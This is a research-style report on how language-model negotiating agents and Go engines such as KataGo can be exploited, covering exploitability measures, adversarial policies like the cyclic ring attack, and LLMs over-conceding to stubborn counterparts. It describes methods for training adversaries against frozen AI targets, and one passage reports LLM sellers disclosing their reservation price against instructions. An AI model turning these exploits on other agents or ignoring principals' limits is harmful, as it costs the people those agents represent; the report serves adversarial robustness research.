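# Exploitability of language-model agents in negotiation, bargaining and repeated games

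## Games, agents and what it means to exploit a player

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over several turns with a role, a goal and a set of permitted actions. It might bargain over the price of a bicycle on an owner's behalf, or play ten rounds of a simple game for points. According to *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, such agents increasingly negotiate for users and firms, and the other side has a reason to look for their weaknesses. Since 2023, researchers have measured how much these agents lose in negotiations, bargaining games and repeated games against opponents that try to take advantage of them.

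In game theory, a player is exploitable to the extent that someone who knows how it plays can profit from that knowledge. The best-known cases in AI come from Go, where adversaries have beaten superhuman programs by steering them into rare kinds of position. Language-model agents may fail in the same narrow way, but they may also fail for more ordinary reasons, by giving in to pressure or believing false statements. Telling these failures apart requires knowing which losses count as exploitation. In this report, the *target* is the agent whose weaknesses an experiment tests, and the *counterpart* is the other player, hostile or not.

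### The games

In a price negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange offers and messages until one of them accepts, walks away or runs out of turns. Each has a reservation price, the worst price it would accept. Suppose the seller of a bicycle will take no less than 60 dollars and the buyer will pay no more than 100. A sale at any price in between benefits both. At 70, the seller's surplus, its gain relative to its reservation price, is 10, and the buyer's is 30. A player's outside option is what it receives if there is no deal. Negotiation manuals call this the BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). If a neighbour has already offered the seller 75, that offer is the seller's outside option and raises its reservation price from 60 to 75.

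Usually neither side knows the other's reservation price, so each has a motive to misstate its own. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) has pairs of agents haggle over goods such as a one-kilogram bag of rice. It uses the Nash bargaining solution as its reference point, which is the deal that maximizes the product of the two surpluses. For the bicycle, this is the midpoint, 80, where the product is 20 × 20 = 400. At 70 it is only 10 × 30 = 300. Free conversation makes such experiments hard to score, since an agent may seem to agree to a price without committing to it. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) therefore separates binding offers from ordinary messages, so the researchers can compute each side's surplus without interpreting the dialogue.

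In the classic version of ultimatum bargaining, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer version in which either player may propose a split of 100 during a game of at most ten turns. Each player has a private cost of 30, so its surplus from an agreement is its share minus 30. Any agreement therefore yields a combined surplus of 40, and without one both players get zero.

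In other experiments, players bargain over several items at once. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, had language models negotiate how to divide a set of items that the players valued differently. Suppose a lamp is worth 8 to one player and 2 to the other, and a radio is worth 2 and 8. If each player gets the item they value more, each receives 8; if they get the opposite items, each receives 2. Playing well depends partly on finding trades that benefit both players and partly on getting the larger share of the gains.

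A repeated matrix game is much simpler. Two players simultaneously choose from a short list of actions, a fixed table gives their payoffs, and they repeat this for many rounds. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, they earn 3 points each, and if both defect, they earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) uses a ten-round version with twice these payoffs.

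### Best responses and the zero-sum case

A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most against a given strategy of the other player. The best response to someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors is to always play paper. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing only their own. Two people who pick rock, paper and scissors at random with equal odds are in equilibrium. Two players who defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma are also in equilibrium, because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 point to 0.

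A choice is dominated if another available choice would leave the player better off whatever the other side does. Cooperating in a one-round prisoner's dilemma is dominated because defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Over ten rounds, this argument applies only to the last round, because cooperating earlier may lead the other player to cooperate in return. In a clearer example from bargaining, a player in Wang and colleagues' game who accepts 5 of the 100 ends with a surplus of −25, when refusing every offer would have guaranteed zero.

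In a zero-sum game one side's gain is always the other's loss. Two-player games of this sort have a *value*, the average payoff that a player can secure by playing well no matter what the other does. The exploitability of the target's strategy is this value minus what the target earns against a best response. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give essentially this formula:

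E(s) = V − u(s, b(s))

Here *s* is the target's strategy, *b(s)* is the counterpart's best response to it, *u* is the target's average payoff and *V* is the value of the game.

Matching pennies illustrates exploitability. Two players each show one side of a coin. The target wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. A player who randomly shows heads half the time breaks even on average against anyone, so the value of the game is 0. If the target shows heads 60 percent of the time, the counterpart's best response is to show tails in every round. The target then wins 40 percent of rounds and loses 60 percent, for an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so its exploitability is 0.2 per round. A player who strictly alternates heads and tails also shows each side half the time, but a counterpart who has noticed the pattern wins every round.

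A counterpart who tosses a fair coin wins nothing from the 60 percent player. Ordinary matches, even against sound opponents, can therefore fail to reveal a weakness. Timbers and colleagues found this in Leduc poker, a small version of poker. They trained a program with a standard learning method, and it lost to a program close to equilibrium by 0.72 per game. Best responses to the trained program, summed over the two seats, gained 4.78, slightly more than the 4.74 that best responses gain against a player who acts randomly.

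Exploitability measures the size of a player's worst loss but not how hard an opponent has to work to cause it, which matters for any comparison with Go. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability, the maximum, as a program that always resigns. They suggest also looking at how much training an adversary needs before it learns the exploit.

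### When both sides can gain

*Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) measures exploitability by the counterpart's gain, which is what the counterpart earns with its best response minus what it would earn in equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, this equals the target's loss, since every point the target loses goes to the counterpart. The two numbers differ in general-sum games such as negotiations and the prisoner's dilemma, where both sides can gain or lose together.

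Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave current models a variant of matching pennies in which the difference is easy to compute. In one version, Row earns 80 dollars if the choices are Top and Left, 20 if they are Bottom and Right, and 10 otherwise. Column earns 10 dollars in those first two cases and 20 otherwise. In equilibrium, Row picks Top half the time, because only an even mix makes Left and Right equally good for Column, and Column picks Left one time in eight. Row then averages 18.75 dollars and Column 15. If Row always plays Top to try for the 80 dollars, Column's best response is always to play Right. Row then earns 10 dollars, 8.75 less than in equilibrium, and Column earns 20, which is 5 more.

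In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma the gap can be wider. Two players who cooperate throughout earn 30 each. If the target always cooperates, the counterpart's best response is to defect in every round, which earns the counterpart 50 and leaves the target 0. A target that plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the counterpart's previous move, loses far less. The counterpart's best response is then to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, when the target can no longer retaliate. The counterpart earns 27 + 5 = 32, and the target earns 27.

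| Target's strategy | Each player's score when two copies meet | Counterpart's score with a best response | Target's score | Counterpart's gain | Target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 50 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 32 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows why low exploitability is worth having only together with a decent score. Nobody can exploit a player who always defects, but two such players end up with a third of what two cooperators earn.

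Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, proved a general result behind the middle row. In any symmetric game with two players and two actions, an opponent's total lead over tit-for-tat never exceeds the largest payoff difference possible in a single round, whatever the game's length or the opponent's strategy. To defect against a cooperating tit-for-tat a second time, the opponent must first cooperate while tit-for-tat defects, which erases the lead. The limit here is 5 points, which the 32–27 result reaches. But the theorem limits only the gap between the players' totals. A counterpart who defects in every round also finishes 5 points ahead, at 14–9, but leaves the target with 9 points instead of 27.

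The most profitable way to play against tit-for-tat is therefore different from the most harmful. An adversary seeking profit would cooperate for nine rounds and then defect, while one seeking to do damage would defect from the start. In a zero-sum game the two would play identically. The zero-sum formula for exploitability also fails here. In every Nash equilibrium of the ten-round game, both players defect throughout and earn 10, because the incentive to defect in the last round removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Using that 10 as the value of the game, and subtracting the 27 that tit-for-tat earns against the profit-seeking adversary, gives an exploitability of 10 − 27 = −17, which makes no sense as a measure of weakness.

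Bargaining games may have no single equilibrium to serve as a baseline. In one equilibrium of the classic ultimatum game, the responder refuses anything under half and the proposer offers half. In another, the responder takes any offer and the proposer offers next to nothing. A share below one half is therefore not by itself exploitation. The bicycle seller who settles at 70 gets a quarter of the available surplus, but that may be a sensible deal if buyers are scarce. A responder who accepts 1 out of 100 in a one-shot game is playing a best response. A player's income can also rise while its share falls. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 5,000 games and more than 30 models, finds that more capable agents raise the joint surplus and also extract more from weaker ones. For example, a weaker agent that went from 20 out of 40 to 22 out of 60 would have a smaller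 share but more money.

Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by picking games whose equilibria they can calculate. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* does this with auctions, markets and public goods games, and compares the agents' earnings with the equilibrium prediction and with their results against rational and adversarial opponents. Such games are less realistic, since few everyday negotiations have a known solution.

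Agents may also be more exploitable in general-sum games than in Go. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) notes that agents trained in games where both sides can gain may learn to cooperate in ways an opponent can abuse, whereas training in a zero-sum game does not reward trust.

### Three tests for exploitation

The clearest evidence of exploitation is a dominated choice. A buyer that pays more than its reservation price loses money it could have saved by refusing, and we need no theory of fair division or equilibrium to see that. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* records such cases for every pairing of models in both roles, which shows whether some models get others to accept bad deals. In Wang and colleagues' ultimatum game, a counterpart surplus above 40 means the target accepted a loss. This test is strict and misses a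 lot of exploitation. For example, a bicycle seller who always gives in at 61 never fails it. The test also suits some games badly. In an auction where both bidders value the item at 30, a target that lets its rival win for 4 has not lost anything it owned. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a rival's surplus of 25 or more as the warning sign in that game, a threshold that is reasonable but their own choice.

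To detect the seller who gives in at 61, researchers compare what a player earns when everyone behaves normally with what an adversary earns in that player's place. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) defines the exact measure as the most each player could gain by switching strategy while the others keep theirs, averaged over the players. This average is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, it is 20 for two constant cooperators, 2 for two tit-for-tat players and 0 for two constant defectors.

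In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) measured an approximate form of exploitability in the language models of that time. They used a variant of the board game Diplomacy in which seven players score by holding territory while keeping few armies. With one adversary, exploitability was the adversary's score minus what the same seat earned in ordinary play. With two adversaries, it was the smaller of their two gains. Measured exploitability was lower with two adversaries because they had to share the territory they conquered, even though together they conquered more of the map. An adversary's measured gain can thus fall while the damage to the targets grows, so reporting only one of the two gives an incomplete result.

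Regret against a pool of strategies is the gap between what the target earned and what the best alternative would have earned against the same counterparts, so measuring it requires no special adversary. The choice of pool can change which strategy has the largest regret. Suppose the pool for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma has one player who always defects, one who plays tit-for-tat and one who always cooperates. Constant defection then averages 24.7 points, tit-for-tat 23 and constant cooperation 20, so constant cooperation has the largest regret, at 4.7. If a second tit-for-tat player replaces the constant cooperator in the pool, constant defection's average falls to 12.7 while the other two stay the same, and constant defection has the largest regret.

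Smithline and colleagues treat each language model as one strategy in a larger game, estimate the payoffs from actual negotiations, and look for the game's equilibria. Regret in this game is what a user would gain by choosing a better model to negotiate for them.

Low regret does not always indicate good play. *GTBench* (2024), an early benchmark, used regret to approximate the distance from equilibrium. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the small open model CodeLlama-34b did better than GPT-4 on this measure because it defected far more often. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) describes a learning program for repeated rock-paper-scissors that lost very little to any member of its pool but also won almost nothing, and its combined score was lower than that of a player choosing at random.

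### Kinds of counterpart

The weaknesses these tests can find depend on the opponent. A *scripted adversary* follows a fixed rule or persona written by the experimenters. The simplest rules are a few lines of code, such as "defect every round" or "open at 40 and never go above 65". A scripted adversary treats every target alike, which makes models easy to compare, but it tests only for the weakness its author had in mind. Li and colleagues add that developing a program against fixed opponents can reward it for adapting to those opponents' particular flaws.

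Experimenters can also prompt a language model to play a persona, such as a stubborn seller or an angry buyer. The persona stays fixed while the model writes its own messages, so the pressure sounds more natural and varies more. If the target holds firm, it may be robust, or the other model may have played its persona badly.

An *optimised adversary* is one that researchers improve against a particular target. In prompt search, a program writes many variants of the adversary's instructions, plays each against the frozen target for several games, keeps those that earn the most and repeats the cycle. Wang and colleagues select variants only by the adversary's average surplus, so any tactic that raises it survives, whether or not it looks like an attack. Reinforcement learning instead changes the adversary's own parameters through trial and error. Because the target is frozen, it can be treated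 as part of the environment, and ordinary single-player training methods apply. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, computes exact best responses in small games and uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary for video games, where exact calculation is infeasible. This training requires many games against the target but no access to its parameters.

Some counterparts fall between these kinds. Mukobi and colleagues' adversary began by playing as an ordinary GPT-4 agent. Once the other players had ten or fewer armies, or three game years had passed, it switched to a reinforcement-learning policy from *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020). Near the end, it disarmed again to collect points. The experimenters wrote the switching rule, and the learned policy had been trained on standard Diplomacy without any practice against the target. Even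 so, the adversary worked much better than language models merely prompted to exploit the others.

An adversary's winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better adversary may exist. That bound can be well below the true value, even for very bad players. Timbers and colleagues tested two methods against deliberately poor strategies in a two-player poker game, where they could calculate each strategy's exact exploitability. Their trained adversary reached 99 percent of the exact value against a player who acts at random, but only 69 percent against one who always calls. An older search method with hand-written poker knowledge reached 65 percent against the random player and 99 percent against the one who always calls. Resistance to one adversary is therefore little evidence of resistance to another, though a single reliable exploit is enough to establish a weakness.

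The bound applies to averages over many games, and small samples can overstate it. If researchers try dozens of adversaries and report the best score, part of that score will be luck. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by testing the finished adversary in 20 further games. Mukobi and colleagues played only one game with each of several adversaries and took the largest gain, which tends to inflate the estimate.

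## Blind spots in game-playing engines

Go is a two-player, zero-sum game in which players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are called its liberties, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses the network to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, each roughly one position examined before a move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that the strongest KataGo network of 2022 played like a weak professional without search and better than any human when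 it used more than 128 visits per move. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, as 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). But Shin had a two-stone head start, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026).

### Training against a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues tried to approximate a best response to KataGo. They could run its network on any position but not read its parameters. In ordinary self-play, a program learns from the moves of both sides. Their adversary instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. These predictions left out KataGo's search, so they took little compute but were imperfect.

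The adversary started with random parameters and a much smaller network, so it would have learned little from losing every game to a superhuman opponent. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a later version each time it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the newest version playing without search, they raised KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits, requiring a 75 percent win rate before each step.

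The first training run produced a crude trick. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. KataGo, playing without search, rated the game as won and passed. The adversary also passed, which ended the game. KataGo lost because the computer rules it had trained on gave it no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. The trick worked in 99.9 percent of games, but failed once KataGo searched even 32 positions per move. The researchers blocked it with a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

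They next trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found what they call the cyclic attack. Training it took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

### What happens on the board

In a typical game that the researchers analysed, the adversary plays badly from the start, and KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances passes 90 percent before move 10. Around move 20, the adversary starts a small group that looks certain to be captured in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounds it. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounds KataGo's stones in turn, until they form a large connected ring with enemy stones inside and outside. Up to move 189, KataGo can save the ring with a simple move that someone with a few months' experience might find, but it plays elsewhere and loses the ring and therefore the game. In most such games, KataGo's estimate stays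 above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network miscounts the liberties of ring-shaped groups. Information about a group spreads through the network from stone to stone, and in a ring it can return to its starting point undetected. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested part of this idea by changing one or two stones to break the ring without changing the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. The ring shape itself therefore affects the evaluation, although the test does not show that double counting is the reason.

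The adversary always used 600 visits. It won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. When KataGo used 1 million visits, the adversary won 82 percent of 50 games. At 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it won 72 percent of 50 games. More search helps KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence. The researchers took five positions in which KataGo had made its losing mistake and gave it 1 billion visits on each. It still chose a losing move in all five.

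### Against people and other engines

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. On a public Go server it played more than 2,300 games and ended up ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. It was at some disadvantage there because it predicted its opponents' moves as if it were playing KataGo, but the researchers doubt that a better model of humans would have helped much.

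People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and expert player, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the same server, a KataGo program that the team did not run. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman engines. These rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat such programs. Human players did better by adapting the strategy during play. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable too. The engines seem to share the weakness, but the adversary's specific method of exploiting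 it is tuned to KataGo.

### Attempts at a repair

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games from positions with cyclic groups. By May 2023 the original adversary won only 5.9 percent of games against the new network playing without search, and none of 400 games against it playing with search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, again by capturing cyclic groups.

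Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested longer training of this kind and two other defences. They trained a new adversary against each defended network. The last column below gives the computing power used to train the adversary, including its earlier versions, as a share of that used to train the defended network.

| Defended network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Adversary's training compute |
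|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer network | not reported | 78% | 467% |

An attack that does not involve rings also beat the December 2023 network. In this "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones in a shape where it can normally recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The gift adversary won 91 percent of games at 512 visits. Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training, and against the May 2024 network the ring adversary's win rate fell to 3 percent at 4,096 visits and the gift adversary's win rate fell to zero at 512. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which won 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits with a larger, oblong ring. The researchers think the figures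 for May 2024 are higher because the previous adversary had happened to settle on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve, not because the network had become easier to beat.

The nine-round defence alternated between training KataGo against the current adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final network won most of its games against each of the earlier adversaries, but not against the last one. Another adversary, trained without access to the intermediate rounds, won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096, so the defence gave some protection. It also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, and at 4,096 visits the hardened network lost 66 percent of its games to the KataGo network it had started from.

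The engines known to be vulnerable mostly use convolutional networks, which process the board in small overlapping patches and might therefore misjudge large shapes. To test this explanation, Tseng and colleagues trained an engine on a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The engine reached roughly the level of top humans, but the original adversary, which had never played against it, still won 2.5 percent of their games at 512 visits. Convolution therefore does not fully explain the vulnerability, and the researchers now suspect training by self-play. The experiment provides less evidence about how hard such an engine is to attack, because this one had far less training than KataGo.

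In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work, KataGo's developer explained why the repairs keep failing. Cyclic groups are rare in self-play and vary in size, inner shape, number of liberties and many other features. The network generalizes poorly from one kind to another, and an adversary needs only one kind that the network still misjudges.

It is unclear whether current engines still have the weakness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust but still vulnerable. KataGo's main training run had also moved to transformers by September 2026, but the 2024 experiment is a reason to doubt that this change alone removes the weakness. In August 2026 the former world number one Ke Jie said that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing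 like a fool, even after giving them nine stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). However, Ke did not name a current network, and the nine-stone handicap is the same as in Pelrine's games from years earlier.

### Six marks of a blind spot

The Go results suggest a definition of a blind spot with six marks, each of which an experiment can check:

1. The target is otherwise very strong: it does well against capable opponents who do not bring about the situation in question.
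2. Optimisation finds the failure: training or searching against the target reveals it, while ordinary matches and simple scripts do not.
3. The adversary is weak against others: it does badly against ordinary competent players.
4. A modest human would avoid the failure: someone of ordinary skill, put in the target's place at the critical moment, would choose better.
5. The failure returns after patching: a new adversary, trained against the repaired target, wins through the same kind of mistake.
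6. The failure transfers: the same tactic works against other systems, with little or no further training.

A blind spot requires a strong target, a weak adversary and a mistake that is easy to avoid. If the target plays badly in general, another way to beat it is just another example of bad play. If the adversary also beats everyone else, it may just be the better player. For this reason, Wang, Gleave and colleagues checked whether the adversary that beat KataGo lost to players KataGo could beat. They also tracked how much compute the adversary's training used, to make sure they had not just built a stronger KataGo. In bargaining, the equivalent check is whether a tactic that earns a lot from the target earns little from other counterparts.

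Comparing an engine with a person of ordinary skill distinguishes a blind spot from a problem that is hard for everyone. In the precise version of this test by Tseng and colleagues, an observer who knows everything about the game picks moments at which such a person, without the benefit of hindsight, takes over the target's decisions. The target fails if that person would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits. For example, one early version of KataGo resisted an attack that beat much stronger versions, apparently because it made many needless defensive moves and some happened to save the threatened group.

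The ring attack exploits the same weakness whether a program or Pelrine plays it, so how a failure is discovered matters little. Optimisation mattered in Go because self-play had already removed most of the easily found mistakes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues also tried simple scripts, such as playing random moves along the edge or mirroring KataGo's last move, and these almost never beat the patched program. An agent not trained through self-play may still have weaknesses that a few lines of code can exploit.

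A weakness also doesn't have to return after patching to count as a blind spot. The gift attack would have been one even if a single round of retraining had removed it for good, because a human can avoid it by not offering the stones. When a weakness does return, that suggests the network has learned to handle particular examples without learning the general idea.

When an attack transfers to other systems, this suggests that they share a cause, such as a common training method, but a failure peculiar to one system can be just as severe. Transfer also isn't enough to show a blind spot, because a tactic that works on every opponent may just be good play. The ring attack works on several engines, but it still exposes a blind spot because it fails against ordinary people. Researchers who test whether an adversary is weak against other opponents therefore have to include players who are unlikely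 to share the target's flaw.

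## Conceding to stubborn and emotional counterparts

Simple scripts almost never beat the patched KataGo, but very simple counterparts have gained a lot at the expense of language models, which learn to bargain mainly from human-written text. Some never improve their first offer, while others beg, insult the agent or demand more than their share. In most of these experiments, researchers look for one kind of loss, which they call over-conceding.

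### Compromise, over-conceding and miscalculation

A concession is a move from one's previous offer towards the counterpart's. An agent over-concedes when it gives up surplus that it could have kept, given what it knew at the time. For example, a bicycle seller who will accept 60 dollars may face a buyer willing to pay 100. If the seller comes down from 95 to 80 while the buyer comes up from 65 to 80, both have compromised. If the seller comes down to 62 because the buyer keeps repeating "62", whether the seller has over-conceded depends on the seller's alternatives. The price is sensible if there is no other buyer and the seller must clear the flat by the evening, but if a neighbour has already offered 75, the seller gives up 13 dollars by accepting 62.

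An agent can also accept the same bad deal because it miscalculates what the deal is worth. Suppose a buyer offers 40 dollars and a used helmet worth 5, but the seller values the helmet at 50. The seller thinks the deal is worth 90 dollars and gets 45. This seller would have refused if it had valued the helmet correctly, whereas an over-conceding seller accepts a deal it knows is poor. Researchers can't tell the two cases apart from the final price, so they need to see what the agent thought the deal was worth when it accepted.

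Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, ran a related check in negotiation games over issues such as a rental agreement. Before each public message, the agent privately listed the offers it would accept, and the researchers counted how often its next offer was worse than anything on the list. Against copies of themselves, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 kept to their lists 91 percent of the time, and Claude 2 and Google's chat-bison 79 percent. The remaining offers may have been mistakes or cases of giving in, but they were not compromises the agents had judged acceptable.

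### How models concede when nobody presses them

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models negotiating over the same house. Buyer and seller both knew the $240,000 asking price and the prices of similar houses nearby. The seller could go down to $225,000 and the buyer up to $235,000, so a price of $230,000 split the surplus evenly. The human negotiations came from an earlier dataset. Four small OpenAI models each negotiated 100 times against a copy of themselves.

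To describe how offers change over time, the researchers fitted a curve to each side's offers:

y(x) = d + b tanh(ax − c)

In this formula, *x* is the turn and *y* is the offer. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shape, so the curve describes a negotiator who holds firm, then concedes, then holds firm again. The parameter *d* is the middle of the curve, *b* is half the total movement, *a* sets the pace of the concession, and *c* shifts it earlier or later. For the bicycle, y(x) = 85 + 15 tanh(3 − x) describes a seller who starts at about 100, asks 96 at turn 2 and 74 at turn 4, and stops near 70.

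From the curve, Shah and colleagues derive a Concession-Rigidity Index:

CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| T)

*T* is the number of turns, and 1.32/|a| is the length of the stretch in which offers move fastest. The index is near 1 when the negotiator concedes in one short burst and near 0 when concessions are steady throughout. The bicycle seller above has a pace of 1 over six turns and scores 1 − 1.32/6 = 0.78. At a quarter of that pace, the score would be 0.12. The paper defines the fast stretch as the period when the speed of concession is at least half its peak, but that would make the constant 1.76. A constant of 1.32 fits a cut-off at two-thirds of the peak.

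These are the median results when the two sides could talk freely:

| Players | Price | Seller's surplus | Buyer's CRI | Seller's CRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $5,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $3,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $1,300 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $0 | 0.008 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $0 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

People typically split the surplus evenly, but the typical seller built on GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4o-mini gave up all of it and did no better than if it had kept the house. Part of the reason is that sellers built on several of the models often told the buyer their lowest price early, although their instructions forbade it, and a buyer who knows that price has no reason to offer more.

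The index is a poor measure of over-concession because it leaves out *b*, the size of the concession. GPT-4o-mini's sellers were more rigid than people by this measure and still ended at their lowest acceptable price. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers paid the lowest price the seller could accept, although Shah and colleagues interpret their near-zero score as a sign of over-compliance.

A second experiment varied the prompts to make one or both sides strong, with good alternatives and plenty of time, or weak, with neither. A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, but when the prompts also described the house and the local market, o4-mini's median price was 226,300 dollars with a strong seller and 235,000 with a weak one. GPT-4o-mini settled at 225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1-nano at 233,800 or more in all six. Which side gave up the surplus therefore depended far more on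 the model than on bargaining strength. The buyer's instructions named 225,000 as its target, which may have contributed to the prices at the lower end.

Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but they tested only four small models from one company, which is weak evidence for that claim. The models also negotiated only with copies of themselves, so the study shows that they tend to concede but not how much an adversary could gain from it.

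This habit may do little harm against ordinary opponents. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen studies that compare models with people in strategic games, finds that models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium play than people, though few of the studies allow an estimate of how much. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) had 216 people and several leading models trade coloured chips whose value to each player was private. People and models earned about the same total surplus, although the models traded more conservatively. Specialized statistical agents earned the most, with aggressive proposals that the others often rejected. A cautious bargainer's weakness, like that of the coin player who shows heads too often, may become visible only when an opponent tries to exploit it.

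### A counterpart that never moves

The common habit of splitting the difference is enough to explain why stubbornness works. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) built a test platform called NegotiationArena and found that GPT-4 tended to do this. Each new price it proposed was close to the average of the last two offers. Suppose the bicycle seller opens at 100 and the buyer at 62. If both then split the difference, they converge on a price just under 75. If the buyer keeps repeating 62, the seller's next offers are 81, 71.50, 66.75 and 64.38. After those four offers, the seller has given up nearly nine-tenths of the surplus it first asked for, though each step looked like an even-handed compromise.

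Smithline and colleagues tested language models against a counterpart of this kind. In their item-division game, each player has an outside option, and later agreements are discounted, which gives both sides a reason to settle quickly. For example, a bundle worth 100 now might be worth 90 a round later.

The researchers compared nine variants of language models, along with agents that used reinforcement learning or hand-written rules. They also varied the instructions across seven levels, from little strategic guidance to a lot. They then treated each agent as one strategy in a larger game, called a meta-game, and at its equilibria measured each agent's regret, the players' combined payoff and whether either player would have preferred the other's items. They repeated these calculations on many random resamples of the games to see how much chance could have affected the results.

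One of the hand-written strategies, called Tough, offers the other side only the item that Tough itself values least, and never changes the offer. Two agents built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 accepted offers below their outside option in about half of their turns against Tough. This is a dominated choice, because they would have got more by walking away. Gemini models shared the weakness to some extent. Agents built on o3-mini and GPT-4o accepted such offers much less often, and these two models also had the lowest exploitability in the study and the best balance between combined payoff and fairness.

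An acceptance rate of one half per turn can understate how often a target concedes over a whole game, because a stubborn counterpart can repeat its offer. If turns were independent, the target would accept by its third turn in seven games out of eight.

Tough does badly against the pool as a whole because agents that compare its offer with their outside option refuse it, leaving Tough with only its own outside option. But it is a best response to the two Sonnet agents. An example with made-up payoffs shows how both can be true. Suppose a sensible negotiator earns 60 against anyone, while Tough earns 100 when the other side gives in and 20 when it does not. Tough then does better against any target that gives in more than half the time and worse against any that gives in less often. A ranking by average score would put Tough near the bottom, and someone who read only the ranking would not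 learn which agents it beats.

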